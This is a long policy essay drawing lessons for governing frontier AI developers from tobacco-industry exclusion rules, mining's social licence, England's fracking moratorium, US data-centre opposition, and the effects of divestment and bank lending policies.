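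Campaigners have had more success with disclosure. In September 2025 the UN announced new disclosure requirements for people attending the summits. In June 2026 it held its first open discussion of integrity and conflicts of interest in thirty years of climate talks, according to Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026). But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) records that at the same meeting China and groups of Arab and African countries opposed even encouraging each government to register no more than 500 guests outside its official team.

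### AI companies' part in writing the rules

AI companies already have the kind of role the tobacco guidelines forbid. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) warns that large AI companies could capture this process, so that the rules serve their interests, and that civil society groups might have little say in the drafting.

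The EU also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to comply with the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" while experts were drafting the code. About 1,000 other people and organizations could also take part, but according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, many could do little more than react with emojis on an online platform.

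The code was still quite different from the voluntary codes that tobacco companies used to write for themselves, because independent experts drafted it and a binding law backed it. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025, so the industry evidently didn't get everything it wanted.

Critics have proposed several ways to limit the companies' influence:

- **Restrict lobbying.** Vranken, in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, wants the EU to stop technology companies from lobbying for their own interests when the public interest is at risk, and cites the exclusion of tobacco companies as the model.
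- **Limit their share of the discussion.** Kirchschläger (2024), in *Beware of Big Tech steering AI rules*, accepts that companies must take part in policymaking, but no more than anyone else.
- **Separate auditors from the companies they audit.** *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator choose the auditors of AI systems and perhaps pay them from a central fund. A public board could make auditors rotate and forbid them to sell other services to the same company.

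The audit proposal is the easiest to defend because it does not depend on AI companies being like tobacco companies. Accountants who audit ordinary businesses face similar rules.

The broader proposals would need more evidence of misconduct. *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* (Robinson, 2026) reports that researchers at four universities identified patterns of "corporate capture" in AI policy. But nobody has proof of AI developers' intentions comparable to the tobacco companies' internal documents.

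### Whether the conflict is irreconcilable

A cigarette maker cannot prosper under a policy that ends smoking, whereas an AI developer can benefit from many safety rules. Hospitals will pay more for a model that does not leak patients' records, and a disaster caused by one developer could bring a crackdown on the whole industry. On these matters, the companies and the public want much the same thing, even if they disagree about who should pay for it.

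The conflict of interest is much greater over whether to train more capable models at all. Investors bought shares in Anthropic expecting its models to keep improving, and a ban on training superintelligence would make those shares worth less. Officials drafting such a ban would have as much reason to exclude AI developers as officials drafting a cigarette tax have to exclude tobacco companies. They would need to be especially careful about the ban's threshold, because each company would want it set above its own next model.

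It would therefore make sense to exclude AI companies from particular decisions rather than from policymaking in general. But it is hard to restrict a company's access to certain topics. A company that meets ministers to discuss medical privacy can also bring up superintelligence, and it may be spending money on their election campaigns. Publishing a record of every meeting would help, and could start well before governments agreed on any exclusion.

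### Judging models without the companies' goodwill

A ministry can tax cigarettes without knowing how to make them, but officials can't judge whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon unless people test it, and the developer controls access. Much of this access has been voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and its British counterpart relied on similar cooperation. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to report its findings tactfully.

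The tobacco guidelines would rule out such agreements, but governments could instead follow the guidelines' recommendation to make companies hand over information. A government could pass a law requiring developers to provide their models, test results and engineers who can answer questions. It could then use the companies' knowledge without treating them as partners.

Expertise is harder to obtain by law, because the developers pay far more than governments do. The tobacco rule requires applicants for public jobs to declare earlier work for the industry but doesn't bar them. An AI regulator could hire former OpenAI engineers on the same terms. Some might be lenient with a company they hoped to rejoin, so the regulator would probably also want a waiting period before they could go back.

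### Employees who warn of danger

An exclusion rule could also keep out some of the industry's best-informed critics. Evan Hubinger, who has said that AI could kill everyone, works for Anthropic. The tobacco guidelines bar industry employees from any government body or advisory group that sets health policy. The same rule for AI would keep him off a panel on superintelligence, and his place might go to an academic who had never seen Anthropic's unreleased models.

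A rule barring AI company employees from policy committees would still let a worried researcher publish his views and testify at public hearings. His employer has much more power to silence him. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and they risked losing their shares if they refused. Protection from retaliation therefore matters more to such a researcher than a committee seat. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

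Officials would still have to work out whether an employee was speaking for himself or for the company, since the company might want its most reassuring scientist to volunteer. They could choose the witnesses themselves, question them in public, and exclude them from drafting the rules.

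## Social licence to operate and how industries lose it

A business has a social licence to operate as long as the people it affects continue to accept it, whatever legal permits it holds. The phrase is a metaphor, since nobody issues such a licence. People who live beside a mine can refuse to accept it, and governments can bar an industry's lobbyists from their ministries.

### A phrase from mining, or slightly before

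Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold company Placer Dome, is usually credited with the term "social licence to operate". In 1996 a dam failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. In an American opinion poll that year, mining ranked last of 24 industries, below even tobacco. In 1997 Cooney told World Bank officials that mining companies needed a social licence to operate.

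Cooney popularised the phrase but did not invent it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in a Shell director's speech from June 1996. Two months later, the head of National Australia Bank said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence. The term has therefore never been limited to extractive industries, and it can reasonably apply to AI.

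### Moving between levels

In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who advised mining companies, described four levels of social licence. They used "legitimacy" to mean that a company respects local rules and customs.

| Level | How local people treat a mine | What the company needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They block the road or go to court | |
| Acceptance | They put up with it | Legitimacy |
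| Approval | They support it and want it to stay | Credibility, from making clear promises and keeping them |
| Identification | They feel that its future is partly theirs | Trust, from working together and sharing risks |

A company can also drop to a lower level of social licence. If a mine promises clean water and then pollutes the river, it loses its credibility first, and neighbours who used to defend it may now only tolerate it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which side of the lowest boundary a company is on. Vanclay points out that protest shows a company has no social licence, but that a company may also lack one when nobody protests.

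Unlike a social licence, a legal permit is something an authority grants on written conditions, and a company that is refused one can appeal. Losing a social licence is also different from being stigmatized. Villagers may refuse a copper mine because it would drain their wells, and still think mining is honest work. A town whose people work in a cigarette factory may welcome it while the rest of the country finds the industry disgraceful.

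### Why firms do more than the law requires

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They chose the industry as a hard test because pulp mills smell, pollute water and often make so little money that managers struggle to get funds for anything optional. Even so, the mills released on average only 37% of the water pollutants their permits allowed.

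In about 70 interviews, managers and others explained why. One mill had spent $13 million on odour controls that no law required, after receiving at least 300 complaints a year. Its neighbours cared much more about the smell than regulators did. Another mill had neglected its neighbours and faced so much opposition to a new waste dump that it might have to ship the waste away at far greater cost.

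Gunningham and colleagues argue that companies need a legal, an economic and a social licence, and that pressure on one can make the terms of the others stricter. In 1988 dioxins turned up in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned against the mills, the province passed stricter rules, and German customers began asking for paper made without chlorine. Between 1991 and 1998 the dirtiest mill's discharge of chlorinated compounds fell from 6 kilograms per tonne of pulp to about 0.7.

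The interviews are weaker evidence than the discharge data. Managers like to present themselves as good neighbours, and a mill may stay well below its limits only so that a breakdown does not lead to a fine. The researchers also could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced. But the published version, *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), concluded that fear of penalties and a sense of duty to obey the law could not fully explain what companies did.

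Pressure from neighbours did not stop anyone from making paper. The neighbours wanted cleaner mills, and the mills that responded became more secure. Campaigners who want to end an activity need people to reject it on any terms, which is much rarer.

### A vague term that suits public relations

In the late 1990s, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel wanted to improve its social licence, but they could not find a definition of the term and made up their own. *The Social Licence to Operate* acknowledges that there is still no authoritative definition. This helps companies, because nobody can check their claims to have a social licence. In 1996 a British investment columnist noticed that United Utilities, a water company that said it cared about its social licence, was almost always in a public dispute and had an unusually long list of public relations advisers.

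Opponents of a project can exploit the term's vagueness too. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that "no social licence" has become a slogan for blocking projects that have passed every legal review, and that this threatens the rule of law.

Boutilier, in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, replies that writers disagree about the term because they imagine different people granting the licence. A poor village facing a multinational has a different claim from a well-funded lobby group in the capital. Vanclay defends the term as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, and says that companies cannot assert that they have a licence, because communities grant it. This is a good answer to companies that use the term for public relations, but it does not establish exactly when a company has lost its licence. The loss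 is easiest to recognize when a government acts on it, as happened with fracking in England.

### How fracking lost its licence in England

Fracking means pumping fluid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. In 2011 the company Cuadrilla fracked a well near Blackpool, in Lancashire, and caused two small earthquakes. The government suspended fracking, then allowed it again in 2012 on condition that companies stopped after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. The industry offered communities £100,000 for each exploratory well and 1% of later revenue.

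Many people living near fracking sites were not persuaded. Protesters camped outside a Cuadrilla site in Sussex in 2013, and in 2015 Lancashire's county council refused the company permission to frack at Preston New Road, citing noise and harm to the landscape. The national government overruled the council the next year. In government surveys, support for fracking fell from 27% in late 2013 to 12% in March 2019, while opposition rose from 21% to 40%.

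Cuadrilla started fracking at Preston New Road in October 2018. In August 2019, its fracking set off a magnitude 2.9 tremor that shook houses. That November, weeks before a general election, Boris Johnson's government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England because of the "disturbance caused to residents" (quoted in The Boar, 2025).

Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Keating reports in *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England* that Liz Truss's new government moved in September to lift the moratorium on fracking in England, saying it was right to pursue every means of producing more oil and gas. Several of her own MPs objected on behalf of their constituents. Truss resigned in October, the day after a chaotic vote on fracking, although her budget had contributed more to her fall. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days.

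Making the fracking moratorium permanent has been slower. Labour promised a ban before it won the 2024 election, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, told its conference to "send the frackers packing" (BBC News, *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently*). But Drill or Drop (2025) noted that the government had not said which operations it would outlaw. The moratorium covers only fracking that uses large volumes of fluid, and the climate group 350.org says in its petition *Ban fracking* that companies are trying to use this loophole in Yorkshire. In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government confirmed that it would not ban lower-volume fracking (Drill or Drop, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, 2026).

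Ministers had said in May that an Energy Independence Bill would deliver the ban, as Argus Media's *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill* (2026) reported. They introduced the bill on 4 November, and MPs held their first full debate on it on 2 December. Until a ban becomes law, a future government can lift the moratorium, and Reform UK promised in its 2024 campaign to fast-track shale gas licences.

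Apart from a few weeks in 2022, the refusal to allow fracking has lasted seven years, under governments of both main parties. But fracking was easy to give up because it had never produced gas commercially in Britain, so few jobs and almost no tax revenue depended on it. The refusal also did not make gas itself shameful. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026) says that oil and gas will remain part of Britain's energy mix for decades.

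### America turns against data centres

Frontier AI companies now face a similar refusal over the data centres they need. Heatmap asked the same question in each of its polls, and respondents were evenly split in August 2025 but 75% were opposed a year later. Opposition was 51% in February 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and 71% by the spring, so most of the change came within a few months. The August survey covered 2,045 registered voters.

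Other polls also found more opposition than support, but the levels varied. TechRadar reported a Decision Desk poll in which 69% were opposed. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a think tank that wants more data centres, found only 46% opposed and 26% in favour among 2,007 adults surveyed in the same week as Heatmap's poll. About 28% took neither side, compared with about 10% in Heatmap's poll. The results may therefore differ mainly because of how easy each survey made it to stay neutral.

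Local governments have acted on this opposition, and Ellmen reports that most of the municipal restrictions date from 2026. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which stops construction of the largest data centres for up to a year. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but she chose to act on her own. VanderHart (2026) reported in August that two thirds of Oregon voters support a temporary block on new AI data centres.

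In January 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the AI industry would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved things like health and education. The same month, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other people's bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. President Donald Trump, by contrast, has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty.

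### What people are refusing

Some evidence suggests that people object to data centres rather than to AI. More than half of Heatmap's respondents held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices. New York justified its pause as protection for the environment and the power grid, and Hochul asked officials to consider making data centres pay into a fund for the grid, according to BKReader's *NY Puts 1-Year Pause on Data Centers*. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a polling memo for the campaign group Climate Power, found voters much more receptive to centres that run on wind and solar power. The finding suits Climate Power, which wants more of both.

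If electricity, water and noise are the whole problem, developers can solve it with money. They could build their own power stations and pay for better cooling, much as the pulp mill paid for its odour controls. Their social licence would recover, and AI would carry no stigma.

But nuisance explains only part of the opposition to data centres. ITIF found in its survey that Americans would much rather have a warehouse nearby than a data centre, and even a power plant had slightly more supporters than opponents. ITIF also asked whether the country should build more data centres for particular purposes.

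| Build more of this in America? | Support | Oppose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centres for storing government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Changing a data centre's purpose from banking and streaming to training AI reduced net support by 20 points. The AI laboratory also polled badly, although it would be an office, which makes little noise and uses little water. Among people planning to vote Democrat, net support fell from plus 14 points for banking data centres to minus 12 for AI training. Republicans supported both, but they supported AI training less.

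Location matters about as much as purpose. A data centre of unstated purpose in the respondent's own community had a balance of −20, 18 points worse than a data centre for training AI somewhere in America. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that dislike of AI and dislike of living near a data centre both contribute to opposition.

If people refuse data centres because they dislike the AI industry, their refusal would be closer to stigma, because cheaper electricity would not change their minds. Seb Wride of Public First, which ran the survey, thinks data centres are on the front line of an "otherwise intangible" argument about how fast to develop AI. Town councils have no say over OpenAI's next model, but they can vote on a data centre.

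The polls are weak evidence of how people view frontier training. "Training AI models" could mean building a small program that reads X-rays or trying to build superintelligence, and respondents may have assumed that training uses more electricity than banking. If they do object to frontier training, campaigners could ask towns to allow data centres only if nobody trains the most capable models there. Councils would need inspectors to enforce this, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

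AI developers also have more choice of location than Cuadrilla, which needed the shale under Lancashire. They need land, electricity and a fast connection, and can look for them in another state or country. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "uniquely American" at the moment. Local refusals can make frontier AI slower and more expensive to build, but a developer rejected by hundreds of towns can still train its next model in a town that accepts its data center.

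## Divestment: what selling shares does and does not do

Divestment means selling an industry's shares or bonds, or refusing to hold them, on moral or political grounds. When a university sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them and the company loses no money. Divestment campaigners therefore rely on the sale's later effects, whereas a town that refuses a data centre directly forces the developer to build it elsewhere.

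Divestment could later affect a company's finances. If fewer investors are willing to hold its shares, the share price should fall and the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money from investors and lenders, should rise. If that cost rises far enough, the company may drop some of the mines or power stations it had planned. Divestment could also work through stigma. A university that sells its shares on principle suggests that decent people do not profit from this business, and politicians may then find it easier to pass laws against it.

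### How a sale could raise the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe how divestment affects a company. An investor who wants to sell must accept a lower price to attract a buyer. The buyer pays less for the same future profits and so earns a higher return, which the company must then offer when it raises money. This makes some barely profitable projects no longer worth doing, so the company grows more slowly.

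How far the price falls depends on how much persuading the buyers need.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose investors who own a share *f* of all invested wealth refuse to hold a stock. The others must then hold 1/(1 − *f*) times as much of it as before. This exposes them to more of its specific risk, which is the chance that this company does badly while the rest of the market does well. If they were already asking for an extra return *p* to bear that risk, and they now want more in proportion, then:

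rise in required return = *p*/(1 − *f*) − *p*

If *f* = 10% and *p* = 0.2 percentage points, the remaining investors hold 1.11 times as much as before, and the required return rises by about 0.02 percentage points.

| Share of investors who refuse | How much more the others must hold | Rise in required return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.004 points |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 0.02 points |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.2 points |
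| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 points |

If 10% of investors refuse to hold a company's shares, a company that used to need an 8% annual return from a new oil field now needs 8.02%. On a field costing $10 billion, that adds $2 million a year to the $800 million already required, which would rarely stop the project. The effect becomes large only when most investors refuse.

The result also depends on *p* being small. It usually is, because one company's specific risk has little effect on someone with shares in hundreds of companies. *p* would be larger for a group of stocks that made up much of the market and tended to rise and fall together.

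### What the stock market shows

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate divestment's effect on targeted companies' cost of capital from the share of capital that socially conscious investors control, the share of companies they target, and how closely those companies' returns follow other companies' returns. In a 2025 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they estimated that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and target about a quarter of companies. They concluded that divestment raises the targets' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

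The estimate would be higher if more money were invested ethically. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says an earlier version gave 0.35 basis points, or 8 when he used a trade group's much more generous count of that money. He thought even 8 was too small to change a company's plans. The effect is small mainly because a large portfolio of "dirty" stocks behaves much like a clean one, so some investors will hold more of the dirty stocks "for almost no inducement", as van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton.

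Other research seems to contradict them. In 2009 the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies over four decades. Pension funds and other institutions that worry about public disapproval held fewer of these shares than mutual funds and hedge funds. The shares also returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones, hundreds of times the effect that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. A 2019 study cited in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) also found that companies with markedly lower ESG scores, which rate them on environmental, social and governance matters, had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher.

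Disapproval may not explain all of that difference. Investors could want a higher return from tobacco companies because lawsuits might ruin them, as Hong and Kacperczyk acknowledged. In 2017 David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued that the extra return disappears after adjusting for these companies' unusually high profitability and low investment, which tend to go with high returns in any industry. The effect of shunning is probably between zero and Hong and Kacperczyk's figure, but nobody has measured it precisely.

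Even a large penalty would have little effect on a company that doesn't need to raise money. Cigarette makers fund themselves from sales and have spent billions buying back their own shares, which costs them less when the share price is low. In that case, the higher return that ethical investors give up goes to less scrupulous ones.

### Coal companies and their banks

Lenders can do more damage to a company than shareholders can. A coal company can ignore a fall in its share price, but it has to repay a bank loan when it comes due, and it may not find another bank willing to refinance the debt.

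Over the past decade, many banks have announced restrictions on lending to coal. Green and Vallee (2023), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, scored the strictness of each bank's policy and matched the scores to records of which companies had borrowed from which banks. Similar coal companies could lose very different amounts of credit depending on which banks they happened to use, which helps separate the effect of the policies from the general decline of coal. Companies whose banks pulled out got less financing, found little to replace it, and were more likely to close power plants.

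The published version of the study, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, estimates that the policies prevented emissions equivalent to 0.62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 2024 draft by Green and Vallee put the figure at a billion tonnes. The lower estimate is less than 2% of the world's annual energy emissions, but it is a real effect, and researchers have found nothing like it from the sale of oil shares. ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal* gives the example of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company. Its finance chief called its banking relationships robust in 2020, but three years later complained that outside money was increasingly hard to find.

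Bank policies that limit lending don't always work. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied American banks that promised to limit loans for mountaintop removal, a destructive kind of coal mining. On average, neither lending nor mining changed much. Larger banks, banks in the affected states and banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev suspect that many of the others only wanted to look green. A bank's promise therefore seems to matter when it is strict and someone checks that the bank keeps it.

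Coal was also an easy target because it was already losing customers to gas, wind and solar power in many countries, and a bank gives up less by abandoning a shrinking industry than a growing one.

### Nine campaigns and three waves

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an Oxford study with funding from the environmental group WWF-UK, is the best-known comparison of divestment campaigns. It uses nine earlier campaigns to predict how the new one against fossil fuels would go. The earlier campaigns targeted alcohol, gambling, tobacco, arms, biotechnology, nuclear power, pornography, oil companies in Sudan, and businesses with ties to South Africa under apartheid.

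They found that such campaigns typically spread in three waves.

| Wave | Who sells | Tobacco | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Religious groups and public bodies close to the issue | Health organizations, including the American Cancer Society, sell in the 1980s | Churches pledge in 1980 to take $250 million out of banks with ties to the country |
| Second | Universities, cities and some other public institutions | Harvard announces in 1990 that it has sold nearly $58 million of shares | Harvard and Columbia sell in 1986 and 1987 |
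| Third | Big pension funds and investors abroad | US public pension funds start selling in the mid-1990s | Britain's Barclays Bank divests and stops lending |

After three decades, only about 80 organizations, out of probably 1,000 or more, had substantially divested from tobacco. They had sold about $5 billion of shares, or 1% of the big tobacco companies' market value in 2013. That value had grown by nearly 15% a year since 1995.

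Ansar and colleagues expected much the same for oil. American university endowments had only 2% to 3% of their assets in fossil fuel shares, and other investors would quickly buy whatever the endowments sold. The researchers thought coal was more exposed, because its companies are smaller and their shares harder to sell. They advised campaigners to focus on banks, and Green and Vallee's findings suggest this was good advice.

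South Africa gave them some reason to think so. In 1985 Chase Manhattan told its South African customers it would not renew their loans, and most other American banks that were still lending soon followed. The share of the country's debt due within a year rose from 56% in 1982 to 82% in 1986, and the government had to restrict moving money abroad. But banks were also worried about unrest in South Africa, and many other countries had debt crises in the 1980s, so Ansar and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

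### Whether divestment brought the laws

Ansar and colleagues thought stigma was a much bigger threat to fossil fuel companies than selling shares. Once an industry is stigmatized, even investors who don't care about the ethics begin to expect laws against it. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and investors come to see a 20% chance of a law that would halve its profits. They now expect $90 million, so the company is worth about 10% less. By comparison, the rise of 0.02 points in the earlier illustration would reduce its value by about 0.3%.

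They also claim that in "almost every" campaign they reviewed, campaigners successfully lobbied for restrictive laws. This is the study's most important claim, and the study gives little evidence for it. They list acts of Congress on South Africa and Sudan, and high taxes on alcohol and tobacco, in their summary of outcomes. They record no indirect effect for biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power or pornography, and say most arms makers escaped disapproval.

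The dates don't fit well either. The study dates the campaign to divest from tobacco to the 1980s, but its example of a law against tobacco is the 1969 act that took cigarette commercials off American television and radio. Regulatory pressure also influenced divestment in the 1990s, when, according to the study, public pension funds started selling tobacco shares partly because the US Food and Drug Administration was pushing for tougher regulation, which made the industry's profits look uncertain.

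The strongest case for divestment comes from the South African campaign. Churches and students had been demanding divestment for years when Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which restricted loans and exports to South Africa. But Congress was also under other pressure, because Americans had been watching the violence in South African townships on television and police had arrested thousands of people at protests outside the country's embassy. The Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007 mainly protected states and cities from legal challenges if they divested, so it helped the campaign but did little to restrict the oil companies.

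All nine industries faced a divestment campaign, so the study cannot show what would have happened to any of them without one. Divestment and restrictive laws most likely both grew out of larger movements that were also marching, lobbying and suing. Divestment can help such a movement recruit, but it is not what gets laws passed. The finance professor Meir Statman, whom Ansar and colleagues quote, said that calls to sell tobacco shares served as "prominent banners" for people who went on to win taxes and settlements.

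### Fossil fuel divestment today

Research on the fossil fuel campaign supports that more modest view. In 2018 Noam Bergman, a researcher at the University of Sussex, concluded from a mainly qualitative study that the campaign's direct financial effects were small. He thought it had mattered more by leading people to question whether the industry was legitimate and financially sound, and whether a pension trustee's duty to savers might require selling its shares. His finding agrees with Schifeling and Hoffman's analysis of news coverage, but the campaign's influence is just as hard to separate from that of the Paris Agreement.

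More than 1,600 institutions with over $40 trillion in assets have made divestment pledges, by the campaign's own count. The $40 trillion is the value of everything these institutions own, not of the fossil fuel shares they have sold, and some of them promised only to avoid coal. Climate Safe Pensions, a campaign network, says nearly all pension funds in the United States and Canada still invest in fossil fuel companies.

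Bank lending is no more encouraging for campaigners. IEEFA's *200 and Counting* found more than 200 financial institutions with policies for leaving coal. But a coalition of campaign groups calculated that the 65 largest banks provided $869 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024, $162 billion more than in 2023. The main international alliance of banks with climate targets shut down in 2025, after its biggest American members left amid political attacks on ESG investing.

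### Where AI developers get their money

Frontier AI companies differ in how much they depend on outside money. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI from advertising profits, so they are nearly as safe from divestment as Philip Morris. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside funding from technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, venture capital firms, and funds owned by foreign governments, among others. OpenAI is still losing money and would have to shrink if it couldn't raise more.

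A boycott has the most direct effect when a company sells new shares, because the money goes to the company rather than to a previous owner. Investors had two major chances to boycott such sales in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News, and Anthropic raised even more in November.

Investors showed little sign of refusing to buy Anthropic shares. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The first-day jump in its shares briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic could probably have lost many buyers without lowering its price.

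Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension funds for teachers, police officers and other city workers, came closest to a refusal. In October he wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to delay the sale, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that he wanted the company to first address concerns about its governance, safety and the pace of development. He repeated the warning in November and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported. The sale went ahead about two weeks later.

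Levine had little to withhold. The city held less than $10 million of Anthropic through private funds, according to the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), citing CNBC. On the day of his letter, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the same access as its own staff. But Jinrongjie (金融界), a Chinese financial site, describes this as a first step towards keeping a promise Amodei made in September, so Levine can't take much credit for it.

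### Why funds that might sell are still buying

Most big funds follow an index rather than choosing AI companies one by one. They buy the companies on a list in proportion to market value, so they automatically own more of whichever have become most valuable. *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* (Katz, Chief Investment Officer) reports an Equable Institute estimate that the 25 largest US public pension systems hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies. These companies made up 14.8% of all assets in New York City's funds, or $42.5 billion, and 18.7% in Colorado's.

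Equable counts Apple, Tesla and several chip makers as AI-related, so only part of this money is in frontier developers. Even so, a trustee who wanted to avoid AI shares would have to sell far more than the 2% or 3% that American universities had in fossil fuels, and would miss out on large gains if AI shares kept rising. In this respect, the industry's success does protect it from stigma.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, shows how strong that protection can be. It had refused to own tobacco companies since 2010 and many coal companies since 2016. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions while officials reviewed the rules, which ministers feared might force the fund to sell giant technology companies over their work for Israel. This suggests that a government will change its ethical rules before it gives up the most valuable companies in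 the index, although the dispute was not about superintelligence.

Anthropic will enter the main indexes gradually. The S&P 500 makes companies wait twelve months after listing, which is why SpaceX was not yet in it. Other indexes can add companies sooner. In December 2026, the treasurers of five states asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell to delay Anthropic's entry (Stan, 2026, *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic's index entry*). They cited the volatility of SpaceX's shares, so they were protecting savers from a bad price, not making a moral judgment about AI.

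Many ethical funds own a lot of AI stock, though they have even less excuse for owning it by accident. Ellmen explains that ESG managers bought technology companies for years because they earned good returns and polluted little. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought $7.5 million of Anthropic shares to further their own missions, which they thought the company's mission suited. The shares have since risen about fifty-fold. In the first wave against tobacco, by contrast, health charities sold their shares because cigarettes contradicted their mission.

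No large fund appears to have sold an AI developer's shares because of the risk of catastrophe. Critics did attack Canada's largest pension fund in January 2026 over its stake in Elon Musk's AI company, and one asked whether it would invest in Pornhub next (Welsh, 2026, *Canada's largest pension fund faces scrutiny over its stake*). *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein) reported that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic's listing.

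### Who could still refuse

Investors who are uneasy about AI have mostly kept their shares and tried to influence the companies, as Berk and van Binsbergen recommend. SOC Investment Group, which lobbies companies on behalf of shareholders, has asked Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose what their AI spending earns. But at some of these companies investors cannot outvote the founder, so they give up little influence by selling. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta. According to the New York City Comptroller, Levine and the heads of two other large pension funds objected before SpaceX went public that its planned structure would favour management more than that of any previous listing of that size.

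OpenAI has been preparing its own share sale, which is the next obvious opportunity for a boycott. Refusing to buy those shares would matter more than selling shares in Google, because OpenAI needs the money. The remaining investors might also want a bigger discount to buy the shares that others refused than they would for tobacco, because AI stocks are such a large part of the market and so likely to fall together. But the boycott would have to be huge, because a tenth of investors staying away would barely affect the price, and the foreign governments and technology companies that already back OpenAI could buy more.

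Banks and bondholders may be better targets, as they were with coal. Data centres cost so much that even rich companies borrow to build them, and Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, has borrowed tens of billions of dollars. If lenders refused to finance data centres for training superintelligence, smaller builders could struggle to borrow elsewhere. For now, banks compete for this business because they expect AI to grow. They would be much easier to persuade after a crash in AI shares, when they already wanted to lend less.

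## How industries fight back: anti-ESG laws and political money

Banks can hurt an industry by refusing to lend to it, as some did with coal. Politicians who want to protect the industry can respond by penalizing those banks. Since 2021, Texas and several other US states have passed anti-ESG laws, which deny public business to financial companies that shun fossil fuels. AI investors and executives have instead put money into elections.

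### Who counts as a boycotter

The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 13 in 2021. Some lawmakers summed it up as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you" (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023, *Gas, Guns, and Governments*). Under the law, a company is a boycotter if it refuses to deal with fossil fuel producers "without an ordinary business purpose", or takes "any action that is intended to penalize" them or limit their business (quoted in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2026).

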